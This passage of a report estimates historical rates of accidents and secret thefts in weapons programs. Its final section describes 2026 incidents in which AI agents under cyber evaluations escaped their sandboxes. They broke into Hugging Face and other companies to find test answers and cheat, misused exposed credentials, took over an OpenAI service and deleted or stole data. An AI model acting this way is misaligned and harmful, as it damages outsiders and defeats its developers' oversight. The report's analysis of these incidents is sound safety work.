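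The criminal investigation focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied large amounts of weapons data onto tapes. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling defense information, and the judge apologized for the government's treatment of him. The evidence shows that China obtained some secrets about the W88, but it doesn't show that China stole the complete design or identify who was responsible.

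### A count of the nine programs

The table records whether secrets about bomb design or the production of bomb material are known to have left each program without its permission.

| State | Status | What leaked, and to whom | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Confirmed | Bomb designs and enrichment methods, to the Soviet Union | Scientists and soldiers on the project |
| Russia, including the Soviet period | Confirmed | Centrifuge design, to the United States and West Germany | Captive scientist who returned home |
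| Britain | Confirmed | Bomb feasibility report and later research, to the Soviet Union | Civil servant, then Fuchs |
| China | Confirmed | Warhead design, to Libya | Khan's network, after China gave it to Pakistan |
| Israel | Confirmed | Plutonium production and bomb components, to a British newspaper | Technician |
| Pakistan | Confirmed | Centrifuge designs, to Iran, Libya and North Korea | Head of the enrichment program |
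| India | Disputed | Centrifuge details, to possible suppliers | Purchasing documents |
| France | Unknown | Documents on nuclear tests, to Moscow; design content unclear | Physicist |
| North Korea | Unknown | Nothing public | None known |

The total is six confirmed cases, one disputed and two unknown. The British report reached Moscow in October 1941, "almost certainly" through the civil servant John Cairncross, according to Holloway, quoted in The New York Review of Books. Soviet leaders did nothing with it for months. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the head of the secret police suspected a trap, and the German army was approaching Moscow at the time.

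In Israel, the technician Mordechai Vanunu photographed the inside of the Dimona nuclear complex and gave the pictures to the *Sunday Times* in 1986, for which he spent 18 years in prison. French courts convicted Francis Temperville, a physicist at the atomic energy commission, of selling secret documents to Moscow's agents, but the public record doesn't show whether they included a bomb design. Nobody has identified a thief in India's case, but in 2006 researchers at an American institute argued that Indian tender documents revealed sensitive centrifuge details. The Indian government denied this claim.

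Some of the six confirmed losses were not ordinary thefts. Zippe took only what he remembered. China chose to share its warhead design with one country, then lost control of it. Some Pakistani officials may also have approved Khan's sales, in which case Pakistan sold at least some of its secrets rather than having them stolen. Excluding these three states would leave three confirmed losses: the United States, Britain and Israel.

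Something may still have leaked from a program listed as "unknown". North Korea would have no reason to announce a theft, and neither would a foreign agency that had carried one out.

### Stolen uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone missing or turned up where it should not be. From 1993 to 2025 it recorded 4,626 incidents, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Only 359 of the incidents were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). In another 24 percent, the motive was unclear.

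Most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources from medical or industrial equipment and were unrelated to weapons. Thieves often took them for resale or scrap. 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Almost 55 percent of the thefts happened during authorized transport, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the material is still missing in more than 59 percent of those cases.

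Annual totals can also be misleading. The count rose from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025, an increase the IAEA attributes to late reports of earlier events. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025.

Seizures of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon have usually involved grams. The last seizure of several kilograms was in 1994, when Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague. The IAEA's rough threshold for one bomb is highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. But seizures are a poor measure of thefts, because they include only the sellers who got caught, and the IAEA doesn't know how many sales succeeded.

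The best-documented insider theft happened before the database began. Leonid Smirnov worked at Luch, a nuclear research and production plant in Podolsk, near Moscow. In 1992 inflation was eroding his wages, and he had read a newspaper article about the high price of enriched uranium. Between May and September he took about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, a level suitable for a bomb, in more than 20 small batches. He kept it on his balcony at home.

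The plant's accounts showed nothing wrong because they allowed for about 3 percent of the uranium to be lost as waste during processing. Smirnov worked carefully, wasted less than that, and kept the difference. In October he set off for Moscow to find a buyer. At Podolsk station, police suspected some acquaintances who were with him of stealing batteries from another factory and stopped them. They searched Smirnov too and found the uranium. He received three years' probation.

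Smirnov had about 6 percent of the IAEA's threshold quantity and no buyer, so he was far from arming anyone. But the plant never detected the theft. Police caught him at a railway station, and it is hard to know how many other workers used the same method without being caught.

### The anthrax letters

The letters that killed five Americans in 2001 contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which a limited number of laboratories held. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at USAMRIID, acted alone in preparing and mailing them. It had spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former USAMRIID scientist, who later received a $5.8 million settlement. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

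The scientific evidence came from unusual colonies that appeared when researchers grew spores from the letters. Geneticists developed tests for four of the mutations that caused them, and the FBI ran those tests on more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Eight samples contained all four mutations. Investigators traced all eight to one flask, RMR-1029, which Ivins looked after at Fort Detrick.

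A committee of the National Academies reviewed this work in 2011. It agreed that the genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from the flask but found the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. If the bacteria came from the flask, someone had grown them again afterward, and similar mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and it took no position on Ivins's guilt.

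Other evidence pointed to Ivins, including unexplained late nights in his laboratory before the mailings. This evidence was circumstantial, and the FBI had to rule out more than 100 other people who could have had access to the flask. The evidence that an insider was responsible is stronger than the evidence that it was Ivins. An inventory would not have settled the matter, because a thief could take a trace of the material and grow as much as he needed.

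### Stolen hacking tools

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Many of the files dated from 2013, so the theft may have gone undetected, or at least unannounced, for about three years. The most damaging tool, EternalBlue, appeared in April 2017. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let malicious software spread between computers without anyone opening a file.

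The NSA had reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix a month before the tool appeared. Many organizations had not installed the fix by 12 May, when a program called WannaCry began to encrypt files and demand payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. England's National Health Service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost at £92 million. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

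NotPetya followed in June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it soon spread to company networks around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Two American companies, the drug maker Merck and the delivery firm FedEx, each lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Not all of this damage resulted from the NSA's loss. NotPetya also spread using passwords it found on infected machines, and it would have done serious harm without EternalBlue. WannaCry relied much more on the stolen tool, which makes it the better example of a weapon damaging its maker's allies. Someone else might also have discovered the Windows flaw.

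Investigators have never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers obtained the files. Two insiders had taken large amounts of secret NSA material home, but prosecutors did not show that either was the source. The files may also have been obtained without an insider. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of the NSA's tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The group may have captured them during an American attack, since using a software weapon can give the target a copy of it.

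The CIA's loss is better understood. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a set of documents about the agency's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. The range is wide because the network did not record what its users did. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, and he later received a 40-year sentence that also covered unrelated crimes.

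The task force described daily security as "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords and had indefinite access to old data, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. The unit had prioritized building tools over protecting them and had not prepared for the tools being exposed. Yet the network met every agency requirement in force at the time. The CIA learned of the theft only from WikiLeaks, about a year after it happened. The task force acknowledged that the agency might never have noticed if the thief had quietly given the data to a foreign state.

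### How owners found out

Very few of these owners discovered a theft by noticing that something was missing. The United States identified Fuchs and Hall from Soviet messages, Greenglass from a courier's confession, and Seborer from an informant. Smirnov was caught during a search for stolen batteries. The CIA and the NSA found out when strangers published their files. Khan is the main exception, since a colleague suspected him while he was still employed there, but nobody stopped him.

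Except in May's case, investigators got their first firm lead on each atomic spy in the table roughly five to ten years after the spying began. By then Greenglass had left the Army, and Koval and Seborer had left the country. The average delay for all spies must be longer, because these figures leave out spies investigators never found. The Joint Committee's list of three shows how incomplete a count can be only a few years after the events, so any rate based on known thefts is a minimum.

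Most of the known thieves were insiders whose jobs gave them legitimate access to the secrets. That pattern is probably real, but the evidence exaggerates it because investigators can question an employee and search his home, whereas they may never identify a foreign hacker. The NSA case could be an insider or an outside theft, depending on whether one of the agency's staff was responsible or a foreign service broke in.

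Accounting can in principle reveal a missing kilogram of uranium if the allowance for waste is small enough, but not a copied blueprint or file of model weights, because the owner still has the original. Limits on access did more to contain such losses. Fuchs could attend meetings across Los Alamos and gave away much of the laboratory's knowledge, while Seborer probably saw little beyond his own group's work. The CIA kept the final versions of its hacking tools in a better-protected folder, and the task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never obtained them.

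## What rate does the historical record support?

The record supports an estimate that a nuclear weapons program has about a 2 percent chance each year of its first known loss of secrets, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 5 percent. Accident rates depend on the type of facility. Titan II missile silos had one fatal accident per 370 silo-years. Two estimates of infections in high-containment laboratories differ so much that their margins of error don't overlap. The worst accidents have been too rare to support a useful rate.

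### Eleven programs side by side

The table covers the programs whose early accidents are well enough known to compare. "Outsiders" here means everyone not on the staff, including neighbors, prisoners and enemies.

| Program | First known harm to staff | First known harm to outsiders | Known theft or loss of secrets | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear | 1943 | 1945 | Yes, by 1944 | Good |
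| Soviet nuclear | 1953 or earlier | Before 1957 | Yes, 1956 | Mixed, secret for decades |
| American long-range missiles | 1965 or earlier | None known | Not established | Good for accidents |
| Soviet long-range missiles | 1960 or earlier | None known | Not established | Mixed, death tolls disputed |
| German gas, First World War | 1914 | 1915 | None known | Good |
| German tabun | 1937 | Forced laborers, date unknown | None known | Fair |
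| American biological | 1944 or earlier | None confirmed before 1969 | Probable, 2001 | Good |
| Soviet biological | 1979 or earlier | 1971, if Aralsk counts | Secrets, through defectors | Good for deaths, poor for causes |
| Japanese biological | Unknown | Early 1930s | None known | Poor, mostly testimony |
| Soviet Novichok | 1987 | 1995 | Probable, by 1995 | Fair |
| Aum Shinrikyo (sarin) | 1993 | 1994 | None known | Fair, mostly trials |

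The other seven nuclear-armed states are not included here because the public record doesn't establish when their programs first harmed a worker. The count of thefts below includes them.

How many of the eleven "harmed their creators first" depends on the meaning of "first". The next table counts only staff as creators.

| Meaning of "first" | Fit | Do not fit | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earliest known victim was on the staff | 8 | 1 | 2 |
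| Staff came to harm before any enemy did | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Staff suffered most of the deaths | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The rate of ten out of eleven is weaker evidence than it looks, because six of those ten programs are not known to have attacked an enemy, and a single injured worker was enough for them to count. Staff in three of those six, the two missile programs and the American biological program, suffered most of the deaths. If neighbors count as creators, the Soviet biological program joins these three because of the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

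### Why one headline percentage misleads

The share of programs that have had at least one accident reflects their size and age more than their safety. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of at least one in *T* years of operation is 1 − e^(−*rT*), which approaches 100 percent as *T* grows.

The Titan II missiles had three fatal accidents in about 1,100 silo-years. At that rate, one silo would have had a 5 percent chance of a fatal accident over 20 years, and the whole force of 54 silos would have had a 95 percent chance of at least one. If the silos had been ten times safer, the force would still have had a 26 percent chance.

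The percentage of programs that have had an accident also can't show improvement. By mid-1958, the American and Soviet nuclear programs had each had a criticality accident in a process plant, so the percentage for the two was 100. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, such accidents then happened about once a year in each country, before falling to about one every ten years. The percentage stayed at 100 despite this decline.

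### Rates from a handful of events

For *k* events in *T* facility-years, the best simple estimate of the rate is *k*/*T*. When *k* is small, chance strongly affects this estimate, so it needs an uncertainty interval. The usual interval is based on the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events when they happen independently at a constant average rate.

The lower end of a 95 percent interval is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing *k* events or more. The upper end is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing *k* or fewer. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2025), a reference for physicists, gives a formula for both ends in terms of the chi-squared distribution, which most spreadsheets can calculate:

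- lower limit on the expected number of events = ½ χ²(0.025; 2*k*)
- upper limit on the expected number of events = ½ χ²(0.975; 2*k* + 2)

The first number in each bracket is a cumulative probability and the second is the number of degrees of freedom. Dividing both limits by *T* turns them into rates. For the three fatal Titan II accidents, the limits are 0.62 and 8.77 events. The estimate is 0.27 percent per silo-year, and the limits give an interval from 0.06 to 0.8 percent.

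More data quickly narrow the interval. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 exposure incidents, or 3.8 per 100 active licenses, and two suspected infections. That implies about 1,050 licenses and an infection rate of 0.19 percent per license-year, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.7 percent, a factor of about 30. Pooling the 25 infections from 2016 to 2022 gives a rate of 0.37 percent, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.54 percent, a factor of just over two.

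A record with no accidents still allows a true rate above zero. If each of *n* trials has a probability *p* of an accident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It works well when *n* is above about 30.

None of the 32 officially listed accidents with American nuclear weapons caused a nuclear explosion. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because on its own it is compatible with up to a 9 percent chance of a nuclear explosion per accident. Engineers had better reasons to expect a lower figure.

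The rule of three also assumes that someone would have noticed any event that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked before drawing a conclusion from a count of zero. American laboratories reported no thefts of dangerous pathogens in 3,412 transfers between 2004 and 2010. The rule puts the upper limit at about one theft per 1,100 transfers, but only for thefts that a laboratory would detect.

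### Turning a count of thefts into a yearly rate

Thefts are usually reported as a count of programs, such as "six of nine", so the first step is to convert that fraction into a yearly rate, called the hazard. If the hazard is a constant *r*, the chance of getting through *t* years without a theft is e^(−*rt*). When a fraction *p* of programs has suffered a theft within *t* years, 1 − *p* = e^(−*rt*), so *r* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*t*. *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the plan for a study of delayed cancer care in Belgium, uses the same conversion between rates and probabilities.

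Suppose, as an invented example, that four of nine programs suffered a theft within ten years. Dividing 4/9 by ten gives 4.4 percent a year, which is too low because a program that has already suffered its first theft is no longer at risk of a first one. The formula gives 5.9 percent. Because the data are a count of programs, the interval should come from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of trials. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, likewise uses the binomial for a number of patients and the Poisson for patient-years. For four out of nine, the standard binomial method gives an interval of 14 to 79 percent for the true share, or 1.5 to 15.5 percent a year for the hazard.

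Six of the nine nuclear-armed states are confirmed to have lost bomb or enrichment secrets. The nine programs are now about 70 years old on average, so the formula should use 70 years with this count. Using the same ten years would give 11 percent a year, which is too high because only the American and British programs are known to have lost such secrets within ten years of starting. The other four losses came later, from just over ten to more than 40 years after the programs started.

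| Count | Period | Hazard per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 (invented illustration) | 10 years | 5.9% | 1.5–15.5% |
| 2 of 9, early losses only | 10 years | 2.5% | 0.3–9.2% |
| 6 of 9, all confirmed losses | About 70 years | 1.6% | 0.5–3.7% |
| 3 of 9, excluding the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan | About 70 years | 0.6% | 0.1–1.7% |
| 7 of 9, adding India's disputed case | About 70 years | 2.1% | 0.7–5.1% |

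A better method counts the years each program was at risk of a first loss, from the start of serious work until the loss happened, or until now if none is known. The total is roughly 280 program-years, though several starting dates are debatable. Six first losses in 280 program-years is a rate of 2.1 percent a year, with a Poisson interval from 0.8 to 4.7 percent.

The risk probably varied over time. Britain and the United States lost secrets within about two years of starting their programs, when a wartime ally was already running agents among their scientists and officials. At a steady 2 percent a year, only about one program in 25 would lose secrets that early. A new program that a capable rival badly wants to copy may therefore face a risk much higher than 2 percent a year at first.

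### Accidents that never reach the count

These intervals account for chance but not for missing data. In *Process criticality accident likelihoods, consequences and emergency planning* (1992), Thomas McLaughlin of Los Alamos reviewed the risk of criticality accidents in process plants and found only eight reported in 45 years. A review he wrote eight years later with American and Russian colleagues showed that 20 had happened by 1992, and that the 12 missing from his earlier count were all Soviet.

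Secrecy had hidden 60 percent of the 20 accidents, so a rate based on the eight public ones was too low by a factor of 2.5. The Poisson interval for eight events runs from about 3.5 to 15.8, which does not include the actual count.

The missing cases also included an accident with solid metal, whereas all eight reported accidents had involved liquids. It happened at a Siberian plant in 1978, when workers put too many ingots in the same container. McLaughlin later argued that accidents with solid metal were even less likely than those with liquids.

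Under-reporting, like secrecy, makes the recorded number of accidents too low, but it has a different cause and happens even where the law requires reports. Often the worker who had the accident doesn't report it. *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* found that 89 of the 116 people surveyed had experienced an incident such as a spill or a needle injury, and only 63 percent of those 89 had reported it. Most worked in ordinary public clinics and hospitals, and only 22 percent of those surveyed were at a facility with a system for reporting exposures, so the 63 percent figure may be a poor guide to high-containment laboratories.

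Fear of punishment makes this worse. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute at least one criticality accident and a death to a supervisor who was trying to bring a process back within its limits before managers found out.

Even when a laboratory infection is reported, it may not be published. Robert Pike, who cataloged laboratory infections in the 1970s, found that only 64 percent of those he knew about had been published, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*. Correcting for that gap means multiplying a published count by about 1.6. This multiplier is a minimum, because Pike's catalog could not include infections that nobody told him about. The anonymous Belgian survey suggests a multiplier of 26 to 33 for publicly recorded infections in Belgium.

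Official systems fall somewhere between these extremes, but nobody knows where. Canadian inspectors compare each laboratory's internal records with its reports to the government, yet Balbontin and colleagues write that it has not been possible to measure under-reporting in the system. The comparison can reveal incidents that a laboratory recorded but didn't report, but not incidents that workers never mentioned. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests testing whether a conclusion still holds when the number of observed cases is multiplied by up to ten. That is a sensible check on any laboratory rate, though the factor of ten is a convention rather than a measured value.

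The gap is even wider for computer crime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, and treats the reported losses as a lower bound. The estimate is about 30 times the reported losses, but this ratio exaggerates the under-reporting because the FBI figure comes from complaints to one American agency, while the estimate covers the whole world and includes spending on defense against computer crime.

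### Cases that inflate the count

Other biases make programs look more dangerous to their creators than they were. Programs often get onto historical lists because of a famous accident, which raises the apparent share that harmed their own staff. The table of eleven has this fault, since it leaves out Rhodesia, whose government allegedly spread anthrax and cholera in the late 1970s. Manheim and Lewis list at least 82 deaths from the anthrax, although researchers still dispute whether the outbreak was deliberate. If it was, Rhodesia's program killed dozens of outsiders and had no known accident among its own staff.

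The theft count is less affected by this problem because it includes every country that now has nuclear weapons, whether or not anyone stole from it. But it leaves out countries that gave up their programs, such as South Africa.

Broad definitions also raise rates. Among the incidents American laboratories reported from 2004 to 2010, investigators confirmed only 1 in 88 losses, according to *Pathogen Security*, and only 1 in 58 releases infected anyone. A rate of "incidents" can therefore be 50 to 100 times the rate of harm.

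Better detection can produce a similar illusion. Manheim and Lewis note that a growing share of the infections in American reports were found through antibody tests in people who never felt ill. Without the tests, nobody would have counted these infections. Manheim and Lewis think the real number of infections has probably stayed steady or fallen while the number of reports rose.

Minor incidents are still worth recording. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* proposes a national database of laboratory near misses, modeled on the one for American aviation, because serious accidents are often rare results of common mistakes. The database would help laboratories find and correct those mistakes, but estimating a rate of harm from it would also require knowing how often they cause harm.

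### Programs that change and programs that are linked

Rates from a program's whole history usually overstate its present risk, because staff learn and equipment improves. The tenfold fall in criticality accidents is the clearest example. Going by the American Nuclear Society's dates, the United States had one such accident in a process plant in the 56 years from mid-1964 to October 2020.

But a program can have misleadingly few accidents in its earliest years. McLaughlin and colleagues found no process accidents in roughly the first decade of work with significant quantities of nuclear material. An analyst applying the rule of three at that point would have put the upper limit at about 0.3 accidents a year. The rate then rose to about one a year in each country, more than three times that limit. By then, plants were handling far more material, but their attention to safety had not kept up.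 An accident rate per year of operation is therefore a poor guide to later years when the amount of work is growing fast.

Accidents also stop when programs end, which can look like learning. Manheim and Lewis argue that the risk from biological weapons programs is proportional to the number and size of the programs that still exist, which nobody outside those programs knows. They therefore reject the conclusion that the risk is now low just because there are no known recent accidents.

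Links between programs don't consistently raise or lower the estimated rate, but they make the evidence weaker than it would be if the programs were independent. Fuchs and the Khan network each passed on the secrets of two programs. The nine nuclear programs may therefore provide only as much evidence as six independent ones. Four losses among six programs is the same share as before, but the interval for the yearly hazard widens from 0.5–3.7 percent to 0.4–4.5 percent.

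### Choosing which past cases to use

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that forecasters pay too much attention to the details of their own case and too little to how similar cases turned out. The economist Bent Flyvbjerg later developed this into a procedure called reference class forecasting, mainly for estimating the cost of large construction projects. A planner finds a group of comparable past projects, works out the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread. Flyvbjerg says the group must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new project.

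Lipsitch and Inglesby's two estimates for biosafety level 3 laboratories show how much the choice of denominator can matter. The interval is 0.05 to 0.5 percent per laboratory per year when the rate is based on laboratory-years, and 1 to 14 percent for a laboratory with five full-time workers when it is based on hours worked.

The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the rates is probably not due to chance. Averaging the rates would hide that difference, and collecting more data of the same kinds would not explain it. A forecaster needs to know which group the new laboratory resembles.

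### When one event outweighs the rest

An accident rate counts a small accident and a disaster equally. The three fatal Titan II accidents killed 56 people, an average of about 19 per accident. Without the 1965 fire, the average falls to 1.5. Neither figure describes a typical accident well, and just before the fire there were no deaths from which to calculate an average.

This bias usually makes a program look safer than it is, because most short records do not contain the rare event that would account for most of the total harm. After a disaster, it can make a program look more dangerous than it is. The 1977 influenza epidemic infected millions of people, and if a laboratory caused it, that single accident outweighs every other confirmed infection in the list by Manheim and Lewis. An estimate of total harm needs a separate judgment about the worst cases, based on how the hazard works and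 how far it could spread.

### The ranges that remain

| Event | Count | Rate per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at a Titan II silo | 3 in 1,100 silo-years | 0.27% per silo | 0.06–0.8% |
| Criticality accident in an American process plant, 1964–2020 | 1 in 56 years | 1.8% for the whole country | 0.05–10% |
| Infection in an American level 3 laboratory, by laboratory-years | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | 0.2% per laboratory | 0.05–0.5% |
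| Infection in an American level 3 laboratory, by hours worked | 3 in 634,500 hours | 4.7% per five-person laboratory | 1–14% |
| Infection in a licensed Canadian laboratory, 2016–2022 | 25 in 6,795 license-years | 0.37% per license | 0.24–0.54% |
| First known loss of nuclear weapons secrets | 6 in about 280 program-years | 2.1% per program | 0.8–4.7% |

The laboratory rates are probably too low, because workers don't report every infection. Multiplying them by 1.6, as Pike's figure suggests, would raise the Canadian rate to about 0.6 percent. The Titan II rate needs little correction, since the Air Force could hardly have hidden a fatal accident at an American silo for long.

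For thefts, a range of 0.5 to 5 percent a year allows for the uncertain starting dates and most of the disagreement over which losses count. These rates are minimums because they count only known thefts. Over ten years, the range implies a 5 to 39 percent chance that a program will suffer a first theft, with 18 percent at the central estimate of 2 percent a year.

Accident forecasts vary even more with the size of the program. One facility as dangerous as a Titan II silo would have about a 3 percent chance of a fatal accident in ten years. Twenty such facilities would have a 42 percent chance of at least one, with an interval of 11 to 80 percent.

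## Have AI systems damaged their developers or outsiders during testing?

AI systems have damaged both their developers and outsiders during testing, but outsiders more often. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that models under test had broken into real companies' systems. In the most serious case, OpenAI's models also knocked out one of its own internal services. The victims lost data, passwords or control of their systems, and none of the published accounts reports a physical injury.

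Nearly all of these incidents happened in cyber evaluations, in which a developer or contractor asks a model to break into simulated computer systems. The model works as an agent, using software tools without supervision, often for hours. In the most common format, called capture-the-flag, the agent must find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. Testers switch off some of the safeguards in the public versions to learn the most a model can do, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection for everyone else.

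### Thirteen weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report dates the first sign of trouble to 20 April 2026, when agents wrote a file to an internal service meant to supply them with software packages. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and soon agents were using the service as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned.

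On 13 May an agent looking for the same file used a login token that was already exposed on the public internet. The token belonged to a user of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 May agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were.

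The later trouble came mainly from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and the message board. The on-call team advised that the test could continue.

The agents used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken it over. Responders shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

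On 9 July, agents took control of a computing environment a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents were looking for test answers and other ways to cheat.

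Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders stopped the tests after another alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI then realized that its own models had probably carried out the break-in, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

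Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have prevented the outage a week later. It might not have protected Hugging Face, because after OpenAI stopped and repaired the service in July, agents got out again within about a day of the restart. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Tasks that may have been impossible seem to have contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

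Two outside groups, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were running an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

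According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the review's three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their agreement with the company did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. Almost all their data came from that one week in July, so the account of April, May and June rests on OpenAI alone. That account is fairly credible, because a company trying to look good would have had good reason to leave out the decision of 27 June.

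### Who was harmed first at OpenAI

If harm means losing control or use of a system, OpenAI was harmed first. It lost control of its package service on 26 June and could no longer use it as of 4 July. The first known takeover of an outsider's system happened on 9 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

Outsiders were harmed first, if using a stranger's login without permission counts as harm. On 13 May, agents ran a single search with an exposed token without its owner's permission, which few people would call serious damage. At that point, OpenAI had lost nothing and had only some stray files on one of its servers.

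OpenAI's early losses are weak evidence of how dangerous the agents were to their developer compared with everyone else. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines and had no direct connection to the internet, so they usually had to misuse something of OpenAI's before they could reach anyone else, much as laboratory staff are exposed to a germ before the public is.

OpenAI also suffered damage after the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July agents gained control of a group of OpenAI's research machines and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and rebuilt the affected machines. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model. It found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face lost private code, some private data and credentials for several of its systems. OpenAI's report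 doesn't estimate the cost to either company, so it doesn't show which one suffered more.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found in July, and an assessment that Anthropic published in September adds a fourth. In all four, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

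| Model | Runs | What happened to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | It broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It took a company's credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of company data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database |
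| Internal research model | 1 | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

All the reported damage was to outsiders. Anthropic ran these tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, which protected Anthropic but not other companies on the internet.

The security company was not a target. It routinely installs new packages from PyPI, the public library of Python software, to check them for malware. Its scanner installed the package from Mythos 5 during the hour or so before PyPI's defenses removed it.

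In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behavior doesn't match what its developers want. It reasoned that a model told it is in a simulation will naturally treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three in the July report, stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

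By September Anthropic had changed its mind and now found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

This change was based mostly on experiments. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic also restarted the research model, which continued the attack in most of those reruns, so it may have stopped the first time only by luck.

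Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The September view is better supported, because in July Anthropic relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. But the two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still thinks sealed environments would have prevented all the incidents, and they would have protected outsiders even from a reckless model. The experiments do cast doubt on whether better instructions and tidier test environments would be enough to prevent such incidents.

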